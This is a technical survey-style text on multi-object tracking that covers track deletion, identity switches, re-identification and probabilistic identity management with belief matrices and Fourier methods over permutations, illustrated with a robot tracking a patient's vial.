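When a confirmed track gets no sighting, the tracker *coasts* it, moving it along at its last estimated velocity while its stated uncertainty grows. If the gap lasts too long, the tracker deletes the track. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) deletes confirmed tracks after half a second without a sighting, and tracks on probation after 0.2 seconds. DeepSORT, a widely used tracker introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017), treats an object unseen for longer than a fixed limit as having left the scene. But a tracker also gets no sightings of a vial that is still there behind a nurse's hand. In DeepSORT's predecessor, described in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016), an object that reappears after its track is deleted continues "under a new identity".

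### How long a label lasts

Even without any obstruction, chance misses eventually end a track. Let *p* be the probability that the sensor misses the object in a given frame, and let *E<sub>k</sub>* be the average number of frames until it has missed the object *k* times in a row. To reach *k* misses, the sensor must first reach *k* − 1, which takes *E<sub>k−1</sub>* frames on average. The next frame completes the run with probability *p*, and otherwise the count starts again from zero. So

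$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + (1-p)E_k, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E_k = \frac{E_{k-1}+1}{p}$$

With *p* = 0.1, *E*<sub>1</sub> is 10, *E*<sub>2</sub> is 110 and *E*<sub>3</sub> is 1,110. A tracker that deletes after three misses in a row therefore keeps a label for 1,110 frames on average, or 111 seconds at ten frames per second. In an hour, a vial that never moved would get about 32 labels. A label has about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting ten minutes.

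| Misses in a row before deletion | Average life of a label if the sensor misses 10% of frames | If it misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 minute 51 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 3 hours | 59 seconds |
| 10 | 35 years | 6.7 hours |

Real misses come in runs, but this calculation treats them as independent. By its estimate, a label would last 35 years with a good sensor if the tracker waited for ten misses before dropping a track. However, a hand that covers the vial for one second causes ten misses in a row, and the label is lost. To survive an obstruction, a track has to coast for at least as long as the obstruction lasts.

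Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Immortal Tracker*, measured how much of the trouble comes from early deletion. They examined a tracker called CenterPoint on recordings from self-driving cars and found 2,891 "identity switches" among vehicles. In 2,890 of them, the tracker had deleted a track too early and given the same vehicle a new label later. Only one came from confusing two vehicles. The term therefore needs care: benchmarks usually count an identity switch whenever an object's label changes, so the count covers both swaps and fragmentation. (*Fragmentation* has a different meaning in some benchmarks too. *MOTChallenge 2015* (2015) counts one whenever tracking of an object stops and later resumes, in a definition that does not mention labels.)

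Wang and colleagues addressed this by never deleting a track. This cut the label changes from 2,891 to 114, again with only one confusion between vehicles.

### What patience costs

Those recordings last only 20 seconds each, so no track could coast for longer than that. Vehicles are also easier to track than people. With a similar tracker that deleted tracks after two frames, the rate of label changes was 0.24 percent for vehicles and 0.85 percent for pedestrians. Never deleting tracks reduced those rates to 0.01 and 0.18 percent. A robot that worked all day without deleting tracks would accumulate one for every object that left the room, and its tracker could match any of them to a different object.

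A coasting track becomes more likely to do this the longer it coasts, because its gate grows. Gammelli and colleagues give the standard formula for an object that keeps its velocity apart from small random accelerations. After *T* seconds without a sighting, those accelerations add *qT*³/3 to the variance of the predicted position in each direction, where *q* measures how erratic the motion is. On a flat surface, a gate that keeps 99 percent of true sightings has an area of 9.21π times the variance. If *ρ* is the number of look-alikes per unit of area that are also waiting for a match, the expected number of rivals inside the gate is

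$$N = 9.21\,\pi\,\rho\,\frac{qT^3}{3}$$

Suppose someone's arm hides a large tray of vials, so that all of them need matching again when it moves away. The tray has one look-alike per 100 square centimetres, scattered at random, and *q* is such that a predicted position has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre after one second. Counting only the uncertainty from random accelerations gives:

| Length of gap | Standard deviation of predicted position | Expected rivals in the gate | Chance of at least one rival |
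|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.35 cm | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1 second | 1 cm | 0.29 | 25% |
| 2 seconds | 2.8 cm | 2.3 | 90% |
| 4 seconds | 8 cm | 18.5 | nearly 100% |

The number of rivals doubles when the density of vials doubles and grows eightfold when the gap doubles. The growth stops when the gate covers the whole tray, because the prediction then no longer excludes anything. This count is for only one lost track. When several objects disappear together, the tracker has to choose among whole sets of matches. According to *Quo Vadis* (Dendorfer, Yugay and colleagues, 2022), the number of these sets grows exponentially with the length of the gap.

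They found that the leading pedestrian trackers of the time bridged about half of the gaps of up to one second, but fewer than 10 percent of those over three seconds. Their own tracker predicts several possible paths for each hidden pedestrian and drops each prediction after a limited time to reduce false matches. *LVMT* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared the 20 test videos in which its model changed labels most often with the 20 in which it did so least. The videos with the most label changes had an average of 10 objects each, which disappeared for 13 frames at a time, while those with the fewest had 3 objects, which disappeared for 6. Crowding and long gaps occurred together in these videos, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

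A tracker that waits a long time before deleting lost tracks can also keep an old track running after the object has a new one. Suppose the patient's vial reappears outside the old track's gate and gets a new label. The old track continues to coast across the tray, and its label may pass to the next vial someone puts down. *Mesh-SORT* (2023) describes this error and shortens the waiting time in parts of the image where tracks often get lost.

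Even a limit longer than almost all gaps can leave many tracks broken. *Tracking all members of a honey bee colony over their lifetime* (2018) allowed gaps of up to 14 frames, which covered 99.76 percent of the gaps in its hand-checked tracks. A perfect tracker with that limit could still have reconstructed only about 78 percent of the tracks completely, because a track contains many gaps and one gap over the limit breaks it.

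### Recognising an object after a gap

After a track ends, the tracker can try to recognise the object and restore its old label. This is called *re-identification*, and it can use motion, appearance or both.

The motion method extends the old track at its last velocity and checks whether a new track starts near the predicted point soon enough afterwards. *Geometry Beats Estimated Depth* (2026) used this rule to join broken tracks from several cameras, but its score for keeping sightings of the same object together rose only from 14.5 to 16.7 out of 100. The last velocity is of little use after a long gap. *ARC-SORT* (2026) found that 64 percent of label changes in football broadcasts followed gaps of more than 20 frames. In nearly all of those cases, the player had left the picture completely, typically for about 111 frames, while the camera kept turning. The tracker had been rejecting matches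 whose motion did not fit, and it worked better without that check, using appearance alone.

To compare appearances, a tracker uses a neural network to turn each image of an object into a list of numbers, then scales each list to length 1 and averages the lists over the track. The similarity of two tracks is the cosine of the angle between their averages, which equals 1 if they are identical. Yoon, Stanczyk and Bremond (2026), in *Training-Free Long-Term Multi-Object Tracking for Sports Video Analytics*, store this average whenever a track ends. A new track inherits an old label only if each is the other's best match and their similarity exceeds a threshold. On football videos with perfect detections, their IDF1, a score out of 100 for how consistently each object keeps one label, was 78.9 without this re-identification step. With it, IDF1 was 82.9 at a threshold of 0.6, 84.5 at 0.8 and 80.3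 at 0.9. They explain that a low threshold gives two similar players the same label, while a high one prevents a player who has turned or moved into different light from being matched to their old track.

The threshold therefore trades one error for the other. In *CLIFT* (2026), which tracks pedestrians with a laser scanner, slightly loosening the matching rule reduced the number of labels assigned from 5,937 to 4,663 but added 635 identity switches. No threshold would help with the two vials on the tray if they look the same to the camera, because the look-alike would match the stored average for the patient's vial as closely as the patient's vial does.

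### Animals that never leave

In some experiments, researchers film animals in closed containers, so an animal cannot have left. For *Motion-Driven Multi-Object Tracking of Model Organisms in Space Science Experiments*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled the SpaceAnimal-MOT dataset from videos of zebrafish and fruit flies in microgravity. The animals turn sharply and change speed abruptly, and they look much alike in the low-quality video.

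Their tracker, ART-Track, runs three motion models side by side, for constant velocity, constant acceleration and turning. It matches steadily moving animals first, under strict conditions, and then matches erratic or temporarily lost ones under looser conditions. The cost of matching a track to a sighting is

$$C = \alpha\,C_{\text{overlap}} + (1-\alpha)\,\lambda\,C_{\text{motion}}$$

where the first term measures how poorly the predicted and detected outlines overlap, the second how poorly the motion fits, and λ depends on whether the animal is moving steadily. When the motion prediction is uncertain, the tracker raises α and so relies more on overlap.

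You and colleagues compared it with other trackers that used the same detector, and then repeated the test with perfect detections. The numbers of label changes for ART-Track and two common alternatives were:

| Tracker | Zebrafish | Fruit flies | Zebrafish, perfect detections | Fruit flies, perfect detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 171 | 232 | 73 | 155 |
| OC-SORT | 180 | 227 | 114 | 228 |
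| ART-Track | 26 | 85 | 23 | 83 |

A low count of label changes can be misleading, since a tracker that never finds a fish cannot change its label. The learned tracker MeMOTR also had only 26 label changes on zebrafish, but it detected the fish much less reliably. This is largely not a concern for ART-Track, because when given perfect detections it followed nearly everything and still had the fewest label changes. That test also shows that a better camera or detector would hardly reduce the number further. Most of the reduction came from the matching rules. On zebrafish with perfect detections, the three motion models alone left 78 label changes, slightly more than the baseline's 73. Matching in stages reduced the number to 50, and adding the adjustable weight α reduced it to 23.

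Stanczyk, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *WaspMOT*, tested how trackers cope with longer recordings. They filmed tiny parasitic wasps in ten videos of about eight minutes each, with an average of 21 wasps that stay in the filmed arena throughout. The wasps look alike and sometimes jump, disappearing briefly and landing elsewhere. Even when given every visible wasp's exact position in every frame, five trackers scored only 45 to 51 on IDF1. The best of them scored 99.7 on MOTA, which, as with the drones, barely reflects long-lasting label errors. A tracker that had learned to compare the wasps' appearance did slightly worse than a simpler one using only position and motion. Joining broken tracks whose ends were close in space and time raised IDF1 by 6.6 to 9 points, which means many of the breaks were avoidable.

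### Joining the pieces afterwards

If the robot can wait, it can track objects only while their identities are clear and decide later which tracks belong to the same object. Sullivan and Carlsson (2006), in *Tracking and Labelling of Interacting Multiple Targets*, did this with a football match filmed by a fixed wide-angle camera. They followed each player only while the player was isolated, and ended the track as soon as players came together. They linked the tracks in a graph wherever tracks merged into a group or split from one. They then matched players' identities across the encounters by grouping tracks with similar measured features.

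Braun and Mühlenberend (2026), in *Identity-Consistent Analysis of Long-Shot Windsurfing Video*, use a modern version to produce a separate video of each surfer. Their software first builds short pieces of track, leaving a break wherever a match is doubtful, and 598 of the 601 pieces contained only one surfer. It then considers links across gaps of up to three seconds, gives each link a penalty based on motion, sail colour and gap length, and chooses the set of links with the lowest total penalty. On 21 videos, OC-SORT broke the surfers' tracks into 845 more pieces than necessary, compared with 42 for the new system. Each produced nine tracks that mixed surfers, but the new system's mixed tracks were longer. The new system would probably do worse on new recordings, because Braun and Mühlenberend developed it on the same videos and used positions that had been smoothed using the surfers' true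 identities.

The remaining wrong links mostly involved crossings and nearly identical sails. Braun and Mühlenberend tried rejecting links that were only slightly better than the alternatives, but this removed many more correct links than wrong ones. Waiting for later evidence helps only if that evidence distinguishes the candidates.

### What a broken track does to a goal

These papers are about tracks. The consequences for goals follow from what happens when a robot acts on a label whose track has ended.

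A robot told to deliver the vial reports it missing or drops the goal when the vial's track is lost. Failures are harder to notice when the goal forbids something. Suppose the robot must keep the object with label (0, 1) from ever getting warm, and it checks this by looking for a warm object with that label. Once the track is gone, no object has that label, so the check always passes, even if the patient's vial is warming on a radiator under its new label.

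If the old track is still coasting when the new one starts, the robot counts one vial as two. OC-SORT produced 165 tracks for the 88 surfers in Braun and Mühlenberend's videos, so counting tracks would have given nearly twice the true number of surfers. Double counting also affects goals about a kind of object. A robot told to fetch a vial but always leave one on the tray could take the last one, because its records show another. Knowing the true number helps, because if the tray holds exactly two vials and nobody has added any, a third track must be an error.

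A robot may instead search for an object that fits the stored description and bind the goal to that object. If two identical vials are in view and it has no other evidence, it will pick the wrong one half the time. The goal is still recorded as "this patient's vial", but the robot now accepts any vial that fits the description. If it picks the wrong vial and records the match as certain, it will be as confident in its mistake as it would be after a swap.

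Gupta, Gideon and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation*, built a robot that faces this problem because its task is to follow one particular person. An operator selects the person on a screen, and DeepSORT supplies the label. After five seconds without a laser sighting, the robot deletes its estimate of the person's position and uses a map of the corridors to predict where the person went. In tests with 4 to 11 people around, it lost sight of its target seven times, for one to seven seconds, and found the person again five of those times (71.4 percent). Once, the person came back with a different label, so the robot had to bind its goal again. The crowded tests also had five label switches and two complete failures to select the person again.

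Until the robot adopts a substitute, fragmentation is easier to notice than a swap. The old label has no recent sightings and a new track has appeared nearby, so the robot has a reason to check a serial number or ask the nurse. After a swap, both labels have recent sightings, so nothing prompts a check. Braun and Mühlenberend prefer breaks to false links because someone can inspect and join the pieces later, while a false link puts another surfer into the video without warning. This only helps if breaks are rare enough to check. With the three-miss rule and a sensor that misses one frame in ten, the robot would have to ask the nurse about the same motionless vial every two minutes.

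## How doubt about identity spreads and is cleared up

When a tracker cannot determine whether two look-alike vials traded places, it can record the uncertainty instead of guessing, and carry it forward until something distinguishes the vials. *A Distributed Algorithm for Managing Multi-Target Identities in Wireless Ad-hoc Sensor Networks* (Shin, Guibas and Zhao, 2003) treated this as a separate problem, which later papers call the *identity management problem*. The tracker starts with the identity of each object, receives a stream of position estimates, and has to keep working out which identity belongs to which track.

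### A table of identities and tracks

There are *n*! ways to match *n* identities to *n* tracks. Ten vials give 3,628,800 arrangements, and twenty give more than 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>, too many for a tracker to store a probability for each. Shin and colleagues store only *n*² numbers, in the belief matrix *B*, where entry *b<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that identity *i* is on track *j*. Every row sums to 1 because each vial is on exactly one track, and every column sums to 1 because each track follows exactly one vial.

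A *mixing event* is an encounter after which the tracker is unsure which track follows which object. A second matrix, *M*, describes it. The entry *m<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that the object now on track *j* was on track *i* before the encounter. Multiplying the two matrices gives the new beliefs:

$$B(k+1) = B(k)\,M(k+1), \qquad\text{or}\qquad b_{ij}(k+1) = \sum_l b_{il}(k)\,m_{lj}(k+1)$$

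In the earlier example with two vials, the uncrossed pairing had a probability of 0.65. If the tracker was certain beforehand, its belief matrix after that encounter is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.65&0.35\\0.35&0.65\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.65&0.35\\0.35&0.65\end{pmatrix}$$

A second encounter of the same kind lowers the probability that the patient's label is right from 0.65 to 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, because the label is right if the vials were swapped in neither encounter or in both.

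To fill in *M* exactly, the tracker would have to go through all the pairings, so Shin and colleagues use a shortcut. For each pair of old and new positions, they calculate the speed an object would have needed to travel between them, look up how likely that speed is, and rescale the resulting table until every row and column sums to 1.

### Why doubt does not fall by itself

Entropy measures how much doubt remains. If the possible arrangements have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. It is 0 when one arrangement has probability 1, and 1 bit when two arrangements each have probability 1/2. It is 0.93 bits after the first encounter above and 0.99 bits after the second.

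Shin and colleagues prove that mixing events never lower doubt about identity. Any mixing matrix *M* whose rows and columns sum to 1 is a weighted average of definite rearrangements of the tracks. If the rearrangement were known, the tracker could renumber its columns and the doubt would stay the same. Not knowing the rearrangement can increase the doubt but can't reduce it.

Huang, Guestrin and Guibas (2009), in *Fourier Theoretic Probabilistic Inference over Permutations*, prove a more general version, in which the entropy after an encounter is at least as high as both the entropy before it and the entropy of the encounter itself. They contrast this with a robot lost on a line segment, which can find its position without any sensor reading by driving right until it must have hit the end wall. This method fails on a circle because there is no wall. Rearrangements are like the circle in this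 respect, so no sequence of further shuffles can return the labels to a known state.

The proofs assume that the chance of a swap does not depend on which object is which. When it does, the way an object moves is evidence of which object it is. Guibas gives the example that a heavy vehicle cannot turn as fast as a light one. Similarly, if one vial were full and the other empty, the way each rolled across the tray might help tell them apart, but watching them would not help if they looked, weighed and rolled the same.

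### How small risks add up

Suppose that each encounter between two vials swaps their labels with probability ε, independently of the others. Let *p<sub>n</sub>* be the probability that the patient's label is right after *n* encounters. It is right after the next one if it was right and no swap happened, or if it was wrong and a swap corrected it:

$$p_{n+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_n + \varepsilon\,(1-p_n)$$

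Subtracting one half from both sides gives *p*<sub>*n*+1</sub> − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(*p<sub>n</sub>* − ½). Each encounter therefore multiplies the label's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2ε. Starting from certainty, that advantage is ½, so

$$p_n = \frac{1+(1-2\varepsilon)^n}{2}$$

| Encounters | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.554 |
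| 50 | 0.952 | 0.682 | 0.500 |
| 200 | 0.835 | 0.509 | 0.500 |

If each encounter has a 1 percent risk of a swap, the label has a probability of about 0.68 of being right after 50 encounters. The probability that no swap happened is only 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.61. The difference comes from cases where an even number of swaps cancelled out. A robot that needs to be 95 percent sure of the label can go through only five such encounters. Cutting the risk to 0.1 percent allows about ten times as many.

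If the swap risk ε differs between encounters, the product of each encounter's factor, 1 − 2ε, replaces the power. A single encounter with ε = ½ makes the product zero, and it stays zero after any later encounters. A certain swap (ε = 1) contributes a factor of −1 and loses no information, because if the nurse certainly exchanged the vials, the tracker can exchange their labels. The formula depends on the tracker having the right value of ε, which some filters often misstate.

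With more objects the label sinks further, toward 1/*n*. Huang and colleagues illustrate the drift with a deck of cards. Someone picks two positions at random, possibly the same one twice, exchanges the cards there, and repeats. Entropy rises with every exchange until all orders are equally likely. After *t* exchanges, the probability that a given card is in its original position is

$$\frac1n + \left(1-\frac1n\right)\left(1-\frac2n\right)^t$$

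For eight cards and 15 exchanges this is about 0.137, when pure chance would give 0.125.

Once two look-alikes are fully mixed, no method of choosing between them does better than chance, because the robot's records are equally likely whichever vial is on track 1. Any rule the robot uses therefore picks track 1 with the same probability *r* in both cases. The rule is right with probability *r* if the patient's vial is on track 1 and with probability 1 − *r* if it is on track 2. Since the two cases are equally likely, the average is ½. A cleverer algorithm or a longer memory of positions can change *r* but not this average.

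### What one look can settle

Evidence of an object's identity, such as a serial number, often arrives late. Shin and colleagues assume that a sensor can recognise an object's signature, such as its sound, when the object is alone, but not when it is close to others and their signatures blur together. Their method is meant to use a clear reading taken after the objects separate to resolve doubt that arose while they were close together.

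In their example, a blue and a yellow target cross, and afterwards each track has a probability of only 0.55 of following the target it started with. Later, when the two are far apart, a sensor near the lower track raises the probability that it follows the yellow target to 0.9. With the blue target in the first row and the upper track in the first column, the belief matrix changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.55&0.45\\0.45&0.55\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

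The probabilities for each track sum to 1, as do those for each target, so any one of the four numbers determines the other three. If the lower track is yellow with probability 0.9, it is blue with probability 0.1, so the upper track must be blue with probability 0.9, even though no sensor has observed it. By Bayes' rule, raising the probability that the lower track is yellow from 0.55 to 0.9 takes a reading about 7.4 times as likely from the yellow target as from the blue one, because the odds have to rise from 0.55/0.45 to 9.

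The same holds for the vials. If a nurse carries one of them to another room and a scanner there partly reads its code, the robot can become 90 percent sure which vial is still on the tray. This inference assumes a closed world, where the two vials are the only candidates. If somebody might have put down a third look-alike, the vial on the tray could be neither of the original two.

When the history of encounters is known, identifying one person can also settle who the others are. Huang and colleagues describe three people, Alice, Bob and Cathy, who enter a room on tracks 1, 2 and 3. A camera at the door can identify people, but nothing inside the room can. Track 1 passes close to track 2 and then close to track 3. The person on track 1 then leaves, and the door camera identifies him as Bob. Cathy could have left track 3 only by moving to track 1, and Bob is there, so she is still on track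 3. That leaves track 2 for Alice. If each encounter had a 1 in 4 chance of a swap, the probability of this arrangement rises from 3/16 to 1 when the camera identifies Bob.

Evidence about one object's identity affects only the objects connected to it by a chain of encounters. Suppose an observation establishes that the patient's vial is on track 5. Shin and colleagues show that exact updating then leaves the probabilities unchanged for any track that the patient's vial could not have been on, and for any vial that could not have been on track 5. The tracker can therefore skip the entries for a vial that stayed in a closed drawer throughout.

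Shin and colleagues simulated four targets, a tank and three others that sensors could not tell apart, moving in straight lines for ten seconds. After seven seconds, several encounters between targets had made all four identities uncertain. Two readings of the tank's distinctive signature then reduced the uncertainty about every target, because any of the four tracks could have been the tank.

On average, an observation lowers the entropy of the other tracks or leaves it unchanged, but a particular reading can raise it. If the robot is 90 percent sure of a vial's identity and gets a reading that is nine times as likely from the look-alike, its confidence drops to 50 percent. The reading has still improved the robot's beliefs, since 90 percent is too high given what it now knows.

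### Rescaling the table

With two objects, one new entry determines the other three, but with three or more, the sums don't determine all the other entries, so the tracker needs a rule for adjusting them. Exact Bayesian updating would multiply the probability of every full arrangement by the likelihood of the observation and add up the results again, which requires the *n*! numbers that the belief matrix was supposed to avoid.

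Shin and colleagues instead use *iterative scaling*, also known as Sinkhorn scaling. It divides every row by its sum, which upsets the columns, then divides every column by its sum, which upsets the rows a little, and repeats until both are right. Take three vials, with the patient's in the first row and look-alikes Q and R below it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3&0.2\\0.3&0.4&0.3\\0.2&0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

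A scanner reads the serial number of the vial on track 1 and finds that it is the patient's. The first row and first column are now settled, which leaves Q and R on tracks 2 and 3. Scaling the remaining four numbers by rows, then by columns, and so on gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.3\\0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.571&0.429\\0.375&0.625\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.604&0.407\\0.396&0.593\end{pmatrix}\to\cdots\to\begin{pmatrix}0.599&0.401\\0.401&0.599\end{pmatrix}$$

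Shin and colleagues tested random matrices with 10, 100 and 1,000 rows and found that the number of rounds did not grow with the size of the matrix. Guibas notes that scaling produces the valid table *c* that is closest to the starting table *b*, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *c<sub>ij</sub>* log(*c<sub>ij</sub>*/*b<sub>ij</sub>*).

The closest table may not be the right one, because many different distributions over the six arrangements produce the three-by-three matrix above. Depending on which distribution is true, the exact probability that Q is on track 2 after the scan can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, but scaling gives 0.6 in every case.

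Scaling can also weaken uncertain evidence. Suppose that, in the example of the blue and yellow targets, the tracker overwrites the lower track's column with 0.1 and 0.9 and then scales the whole table. The 0.9 falls to 0.77 and the 0.1 rises to 0.23. Scaling rows and columns does not change the product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other, and in a scaled table for two objects this ratio is the square of the odds. A reading entered in only one column therefore multiplies the odds by the square root of the factor it should have contributed. To keep the 0.9, the tracker has to hold the observed column fixed and adjust only the other one.

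### What the table leaves out

Three look-alike vials stand in the three slots of a centrifuge, which spins and stops at a random position. The vials keep their order around the centrifuge, so only three arrangements are possible. If someone instead knocks three look-alike vials out of a rack and puts them back in any order, all six arrangements are possible. Every entry of the belief matrix is 1/3 in both cases.

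| | After the centrifuge | After the spill |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements, all equally likely | 3 | 6 |
| Entropy | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Each entry of the belief matrix | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that all three labels are right | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| After reading one serial number | Everything is settled | Two arrangements remain |

Scaling the table after one scan gives probabilities of ½ for the other two vials. This is correct after the spill but wrong after the centrifuge, when it would make the robot scan a second vial unnecessarily.

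For a goal about one vial, the robot needs only one row of the matrix at the moment of delivery, and that row is accurate in both cases. It needs more information for goals about several particular vials. Suppose each of the three vials belongs to a different patient and the robot delivers them according to their labels. In both cases it makes one correct delivery on average, but the chance that every patient gets the right vial is twice as high after the centrifuge. This application to goals is not in the tracking papers, but it uses only their probabilities.

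With three objects, the probabilities of the six possible arrangements sum to 1, so five of them are independent, but the belief matrix contains only four independent numbers. The missing number is the total probability of the three arrangements that rotate all the vials or leave them all in place, minus the total probability of the three that swap just two. It is 1 for the centrifuge and 0 for the spill. With ten objects, the probabilities of all the arrangements contain 3,628,799 independent numbers, and the matrix contains 81.

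### Adding higher frequencies

Huang and colleagues add the missing information in stages, using a version of the Fourier transform for rearrangements. An ordinary Fourier transform splits a sound into slow and fast vibrations, and leaving out the fastest ones often does little harm. For rearrangements, the higher a component's frequency, the more it changes when two objects trade labels. The highest-frequency component changes sign with every swap of two labels. For three objects, its coefficient is the number missing from the belief matrix.

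The belief matrix corresponds to the two lowest levels. The next levels add probabilities for pairs, such as the probability that Alice is on track 1 and Bob is on track 2, and then for triples. Storing the probabilities for groups of *k* objects out of *n* takes roughly *n*<sup>2*k*</sup> numbers, so ten objects need about 100 for single identities, 10,000 for pairs and a million for triples.

Mixing events are easy to handle in this form because each level updates by a matrix multiplication that involves only that level. A tracker that stores probabilities for pairs therefore keeps them exact through any number of encounters. Identity evidence is harder because it spreads information from low levels to high ones. Suppose the tracker assigns a probability of 0.9 to Alice being on track 1 or 2, and the same to Bob. New evidence then shows that Cathy is certainly on one of those two tracks,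 so Alice and Bob cannot both be there. This is a fact about a pair, though the tracker started with facts about single people. A tracker that stores only the low levels has to discard such facts, which eventually affects the levels it keeps. If it stores probabilities for triples and observes one person, its probabilities for single people and pairs are still exact after that step.

The errors can produce impossible numbers. In the example with the door camera, a calculation that keeps only the two lowest levels puts Cathy on track 3 with a "probability" of 11/9 and on another track with −2/9. The cause is the missing highest frequency. Without it, the stored beliefs give a probability of −1/24, instead of 0, to the arrangement in which Bob is on track 1, Cathy on 2 and Alice on 3, which the encounters had ruled out. Huang and colleagues therefore follow each observation with a projection,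 which finds the nearest set of numbers with no negative probabilities. In this example the projection recovers the exact answer. (Sinkhorn scaling would also reach it in the limit, because the belief matrix contains a zero for Cathy on track 2.)

Huang and colleagues tested the method with eight cameras and 11 people walking around a room. The cameras reported the colours of one track at a time, and there were about as many mixing events as observations. The software treated each exit from the room as a mixing event with everyone else outside, since any of them could be the next to enter. The projection raised accuracy sharply. Without it, the method identified people about as poorly as a simple rule that relied on each track's latest colours. The upper limit for comparison was a tracker that was given the outcome of every encounter and only had to recognise appearances. Huang and colleagues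 conjecture that their own method was close to the best possible.

*Multi-object tracking with representations of the symmetric group* (2007), by Kondor, Howard and Jebara, had already proposed keeping only the low frequencies. It also adapted a fast Fourier transform to speed up the updates after observations. Its method handles only observations of a restricted form, such as "this track is probably Alice", whereas Huang and colleagues allow any observation they can express in frequencies.

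Low frequencies work best when the objects' identities are very uncertain. If all arrangements are equally likely, one coefficient is enough to represent the distribution, but if the arrangement is known for certain, all *n*! coefficients are needed. In *Exploiting Probabilistic Independence for Permutations*, Huang, Guestrin and colleagues (2009) point out that certainty also makes it unnecessary to track all the objects jointly. Their method splits the objects into groups that have not mixed with each other and tracks each group separately. For ten objects in two groups of five, this takes 240 numbers (120 arrangements per group) instead of about 3.6 million.

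The belief matrix can suggest where to split the problem, but groups that look separate in it may still depend on each other. Suppose two racks hold two vials each, and someone either turned both racks around or touched neither. The matrix shows two separate pairs, because no vial could have changed racks. But reading one vial's serial number shows whether both racks were turned, which identifies all four vials. A tracker that handled each rack separately would remain uncertain about the rack whose vials were not read.

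### Making evidence cheap instead

Shin and colleagues designed their method for a network of small sensors, in which the sensor nearest to each object stores that object's column of the belief matrix. An encounter involves two sensors that are close together, but after an observation, each round of scaling requires messages among all the sensors whose objects might have the identity in question, and these can be far apart by then.

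The *information matrix* has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It also has one entry for each identity and track, but the entries are scores on a logarithmic scale. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to *e* raised to the sum of the entries it uses. To include new evidence, the tracker adds a number to one entry. In the example of the blue and yellow targets, the sensor near the lower track adds ln 7.4, or about 2, to its entry for "yellow". This changes the odds between the two arrangements from 1.2 to 9 without a message to the other sensor.

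The tracker can compare any two arrangements in this way, but to get a probability it has to divide by the total over all *n*! arrangements. Mixing events are also hard to handle, because after one, the probability of an arrangement is a sum of two earlier probabilities, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate entries. Guibas describes an approximation for two objects that have become indistinguishable, which converts their two columns back from logarithms, replaces both with their average, and takes logarithms again. This is inexact because multiplying the averages includes cases where both objects were on the same track.

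In *The Information-Form Data Association Filter*, Schumitsch, Thrun and colleagues report that their updates take linear time, whereas computing the exact probabilities takes exponential time. Their later paper, *The Identity Management Kalman Filter (IMKF)*, combines the information matrix with an ordinary position tracker. The position tracker always picks the most likely match, and the information matrix records the doubt about which object each track is following.

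| What the tracker stores | Numbers for *n* objects | After an encounter | After identity evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every arrangement | *n*! | Exact, but involves all arrangements | Exact, but involves all arrangements |
| Belief matrix | *n*² | Exact: blend two columns | Approximate: repeated scaling |
| Fourier components for groups of *k* | About *n*<sup>2*k*</sup> | Exact: multiply matrices level by level | Usually approximate, and slow |
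| Information matrix | *n*² | Approximate | Exact: add to one entry |

A quantum computer might avoid the choice. Belis, Crognaletti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic modeling over permutations using quantum computers*, propose to hold the entire distribution in a quantum state, which would take 62 quantum bits for 20 objects. The computer would switch to frequencies for each mixing event and back to arrangements for each observation. For *n* objects, a switch takes about *n*³ log *n* steps, compared with *n*! × *n*² on an ordinary computer. Belis and colleagues call the proposal a "feasibility study" and have not run numerical experiments. The method scales well only if there are few mixing events and observations, and measuring the final state yields one arrangement sampled from the distribution instead of a table of probabilities.

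Guibas writes that the best representation on ordinary computers depends on how often evidence arrives compared with mixing events. A robot that watches vials jostle all day and scans one occasionally is better off with the belief matrix or its Fourier extension, since both handle encounters exactly. If a reader at every doorway scans each vial that passes, most updates are evidence, and the information matrix requires less computation. None of these representations determines which vial the robot should scan next, or whether it is sure enough to deliver one.

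## Why a tracker can grow too sure which object is which

The calculations so far assumed that a tracker keeps its probabilities until new evidence changes them. Two common kinds, particle filters and trackers that keep only their best few hypotheses, don't. After two look-alikes meet and part, either kind can go from 50 or 65 percent confidence in a label to 100 percent without any evidence about which object is which.

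### Two peaks after an encounter

Suppose the two vials slide along a line, stay close together for a while, and then separate. The sightings now put one vial at 8 and the other at 11, but don't show which is which. If we write the position of the patient's vial first and the look-alike's second, the posterior has one peak at (8, 11) and another at (11, 8). Engineers call this *mixed labelling*.

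García-Fernández, Morelande and Grajal (2014), in *Bayesian sequential track formation*, give an example in which the posterior over two objects' positions has one peak near (8, 11), with probability 0.7, and another near (11, 8), with probability 0.3. The probability that the labels in the estimate (8, 11) are right, which they call the *correct labelling probability*, is the total posterior probability of all pairs of positions closer to (8, 11) than to (11, 8). Here it is 0.7. They also simulated two objects that were at the same position for 20 time steps and then separated. The correct labelling probability ended at about 0.5 in all 1,000 runs.

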